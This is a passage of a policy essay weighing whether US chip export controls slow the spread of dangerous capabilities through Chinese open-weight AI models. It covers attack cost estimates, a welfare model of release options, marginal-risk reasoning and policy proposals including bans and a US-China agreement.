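The other labs make this more likely, because only one of them has to publish. If four labs caught up and each independently had a 30% chance of staying open, the chance that at least one would stay open is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The labs are not really independent, since they copied DeepSeek's openness after R1 and might also copy a decision to close. But Liang Wenfeng apparently told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, so it seems unlikely that every lab would have stopped publishing.

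### Who can train and run the next models

Downloading a model's weights doesn't give anyone the means to train the next one. Analyst Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that efficient algorithms and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier" and that a lab needs both. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, countries could enforce nuclear non-proliferation to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, though it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training.

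The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation fails once a lab publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then download them, whereas a country that enriches uranium doesn't supply it to every other country. If the controls cut the number of labs that can train a powerful model from ten to five, and one of the five releases its weights, almost as many people end up with the capability as before. American companies that publish weights, such as Amazon, can also buy whatever chips they like. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For non-proliferation, the relevant chokepoint is the training of models that a lab intends to publish.

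Controls might also limit who can run a powerful model at scale, but American rules do little to stop an organised criminal group from renting chips unless it is in China or another restricted country. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Buying 64 B300s at $40,000 each would cost about $2.6 million, but renting them at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour would cost about $460 an hour, which such a group could afford.

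Many attacks also need much less computing power than that. Commey cites AISI's estimates of the cost, at advertised prices, of processing 100 million tokens during an attack on a simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would therefore cost under $1,200. Most of those attempts might fail, and a company hosting the model could cut the attacker off. Still, compute doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for a small attacker, and it matters much more to a state that wants to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once. This benefit of the controls therefore helps preserve the American lead over China more than it prevents proliferation.

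### What defenders can do with a delay

If controls can slow the labs that publish but not stop them, the safety value of the controls depends on how people use the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner rejects the goal of keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors indefinitely and proposes making good use of "adaptation buffers" instead. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines these as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. On this view, chip controls could serve the more modest purpose of lengthening these buffers.

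Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case for reducing the harm an AI capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. For cybersecurity, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends putting less effort into denying adversaries compute and more into making systems harder to attack.

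The buffer can be shorter than the measured lag, though. Within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's limited release, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, combined older open models and got comparable results on the same code, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. That weakens the idea that withholding one model contains a capability. But the firms were specialists who already knew that the code contained serious flaws. An amateur who had to choose a target and find an unknown flaw would find this much harder.

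### Capabilities that stay dangerous

A longer lag offers little protection if the older model can already cause great harm. A model that can help a small group shut down a hospital network can still do so after American labs release one twice as good, and nobody can withdraw its weights once they are published. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, therefore recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. It warns that relative rankings cause complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

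Hampton made the same distinction in January 2025. Better algorithms in China are a serious problem if Washington wants to keep China from reaching a particular level of AI capability, because they reduce the compute needed to reach it. They matter less if Washington only wants China to stay behind, since American labs can improve their algorithms too. Hampton used the reporting threshold in the October 2023 US executive order on AI as a stand-in for a dangerous level, and guessed that China could reach the equivalent within a few years.

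China may already have reached the level of capability represented by the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab would have needed only about 1/88 as many operations by April 2026 to get the same result, or 1.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used more than eight times that. If efficiency only doubles each year, the equivalent is 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and V4-Pro falls short. Nobody has shown that this threshold marks the start of serious danger, but any fixed level eventually comes within reach of labs with few chips as efficiency improves. At the sixfold rate, cutting a lab's compute to a fifth delays it by less than a year.

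A few months' delay is a much better defence against hacking than against a new pathogen. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers with an older one exploit them. This protects people less if they install updates late, since GLM-5.3 built working attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. In biology, a better model protects nobody until it leads to vaccines, treatments or tighter controls on materials, all of which take much longer than installing an update.

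### Whom restriction delays

A delay also affects people who would use an AI model for defence. Commey's paper examines this with a welfare model, a mathematical comparison of the total benefits and harms of different policies. In the welfare model, a lab has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The lab can keep the AI model on its own servers, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions.

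If the lab doesn't publish, other people may still find a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a rival's. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication gives everyone the capability at once. What it adds by a given date is therefore the capability's usefulness to a group multiplied by the chance that the group would still have lacked it. With Commey's baseline rates, equal usefulness and a date one year away, the results are:

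| Group | Assumed yearly rate | Average wait | Share of the capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | e^(−0.95), or 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | e^(−0.70), or 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

In this case, restricting access delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, who find alternatives faster. But publishing helps opportunists most, because they have no alternative. Whether the lab should publish depends on how much harm the opportunists would do and how much protection the defenders would provide.

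Whether publication helps adversaries more than defenders also depends on when it happens. In Commey's full baseline, the capability is worth 1.10 units to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. Publication after three months adds 0.87 units for adversaries and 0.80 for defenders, while publication after a year adds 0.43 and 0.47. Defenders begin to gain more at about seven months, which is within the range of recent estimates of how far open models are behind.

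Commey chose these rates for illustration and says nobody has measured how long each group actually needs to find a substitute. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. With wider ranges for the assumptions, keeping the model closed came out best 32% of the time. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right.

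The welfare model covers the release of a finished AI model, not chip controls. Commey says the controls may slow the training of future substitutes but cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. If the controls hold back Chinese open models, they probably delay opportunists most and a state with its own labs or spies least. That fits the non-proliferation rationale fairly well, since the non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses more on rogue actors than on rival states. The controls would also delay defenders who cannot afford closed models or who need to run a model privately.

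Commey's formula for early access gives a rough idea of what a longer delay could achieve. Defenders finish deploying protection at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate λ, and the capability becomes public after τ years. The chance that defenders finish before either happens is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). In the table, τ is the time until an open model catches up, λ is Commey's 0.95, and μ is either 2.5 or 0.5, both also from the paper.

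| Time until an open model catches up | Deployment takes about 5 months on average | Deployment takes 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 7% |
| 5 months | 55% | 16% |
| 8 months | 65% | 21% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% |

Adding three months to a five-month lag helps, but much less than deploying protection faster. The figures are probably a little too low, because the adversaries' rate already includes the chance of a rival publishing a similar model. On the other hand, they are based on the closed lab giving defenders access on the first day, which labs don't always do.

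### Compared with what?

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, whose work Commey builds on, argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with its substitutes. They also note that weak monitoring and the freedom to customise open models each produce both benefits and harms. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without safeguards for instructions on making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is alarming, but to estimate the marginal risk one would also need to know whether the answer was correct and whether Yoon could have found it in a library.

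By this standard, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is responsible only for the roughly three months it was ahead of Ergo, however dangerous the model may be.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each new open model is only slightly better than the last, each release seems to add little risk, even though the series may go from harmless to very dangerous in a few years. Evaluators can avoid this error by comparing each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest substitute.

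The objection to chip controls also requires comparing the open models that exist with the ones that would exist without the controls. Even proof that K3.1 Pro gives criminals a great deal of new help would not show that the controls made matters worse, because Moonshot might otherwise have published a more capable model in the summer.

### What each proposed policy assumes

The main proposals differ in which premises of the objection they accept:

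| Policy | Did the controls cause the open releases? | Do the releases spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | No, or too little to outweigh the benefits | Yes, if the aim is non-proliferation |
| Looser chip controls | Yes | Yes, if the aim is non-proliferation |
| Limits on using Chinese models | Makes no difference | Perhaps, but dependence on China is a larger concern |
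| American open models | Makes no difference | Yes, and safer American models could help |
| Agreement with Beijing on release | Makes no difference | Yes |

Supporters of tighter controls think that the existing ones have not had a fair test. In a report announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (April 2026), the House Select Committee on China argues that the United States and its allies still hold the key chokepoints because China can't make enough frontier chips, but that gaps in policy and enforcement waste this advantage. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counters that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That is a reasonable criticism of controls meant to secure a permanent American lead. It is a weaker objection to the safety case, because extra time can be enough for safety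 if defenders use it.

Looser controls would reduce proliferation only if labs with more chips published less, or published less dangerous models. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't argue for either. They want the United States to keep its models available to the world, regulate AI at home and cooperate with other countries where their interests overlap. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that selling more chips abroad could increase the use of Chinese models, because many companies and governments prefer open models for privacy and customisation, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Looser controls could then give Chinese labs more compute for training and their users more for inference.

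The debate over banning Chinese models grew louder in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, as Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed banning imports of all Chinese AI models, including open ones, according to an essay in Just Security. The administration preferred less drastic measures. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials considered limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. By mid-October it had not listed them over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

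Some arguments for restrictions are about trade. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has argued against open weights and attributes China's releases partly to its usual strategy of aggressive exports. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models will stay far more valuable than free ones and that free ones will destroy the investment needed to build them. Free models are not much of a threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and customers who stop paying have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price. This answers the economic argument well, but it doesn't address the harm a free model could do to people who never chose to use it.

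An American ban would be a weak non-proliferation measure. It would bind Airbnb but not a criminal group abroad, and it could take useful tools away from defenders, such as the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in. Commey considers the related case of a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding a model from domestic defenders would not make that state less capable, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. It would be easier to enforce against cloud companies and government contractors than against someone with a copy on a hard drive.

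A third Just Security essay favours regulation over a ban and supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A Tech Policy Press article argues that such tests achieve little unless governments can restrict the models that fail. A government can order the developer of a closed model to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it would have to test an open model before release, and the US government can't require that of a Chinese lab.

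The United States could also publish better models of its own. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developing safer open models should be a national priority, because otherwise China will dominate the worldwide market for them. A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

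American open models could reduce dependence on China and give defenders a well-tested alternative, but they would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese one. An American model that trails the best Chinese open model in every dangerous capability adds little marginal risk. One that overtakes it spreads new capabilities, and people can strip its safeguards too. The more users this policy wins through better performance, the more it depends on making the models themselves less dangerous.

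An agreement with Beijing would directly address the decision to publish, whatever caused it. There are some signs of shared interest. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. Later that month, the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), though the statement doesn't seem to commit anyone to withholding a model. In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Essays by American and Chinese experts, published by Brookings,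 have also explored cooperation against misuse by non-state actors.

Compliance with an agreement to withhold dangerous models would be fairly easy to check, because a lab can't secretly publish a model for the whole world. Agreeing on which models are too dangerous would be harder. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials could approve a dangerous model that then spreads everywhere. China's draft export catalogue would give Beijing a legal means of stopping a release, but open releases would normally receive a licence automatically. An agreement would also have to cover labs in other countries, such as Mistral in France, since any of them could publish the kind of model that Chinese and American labs had agreed to withhold.
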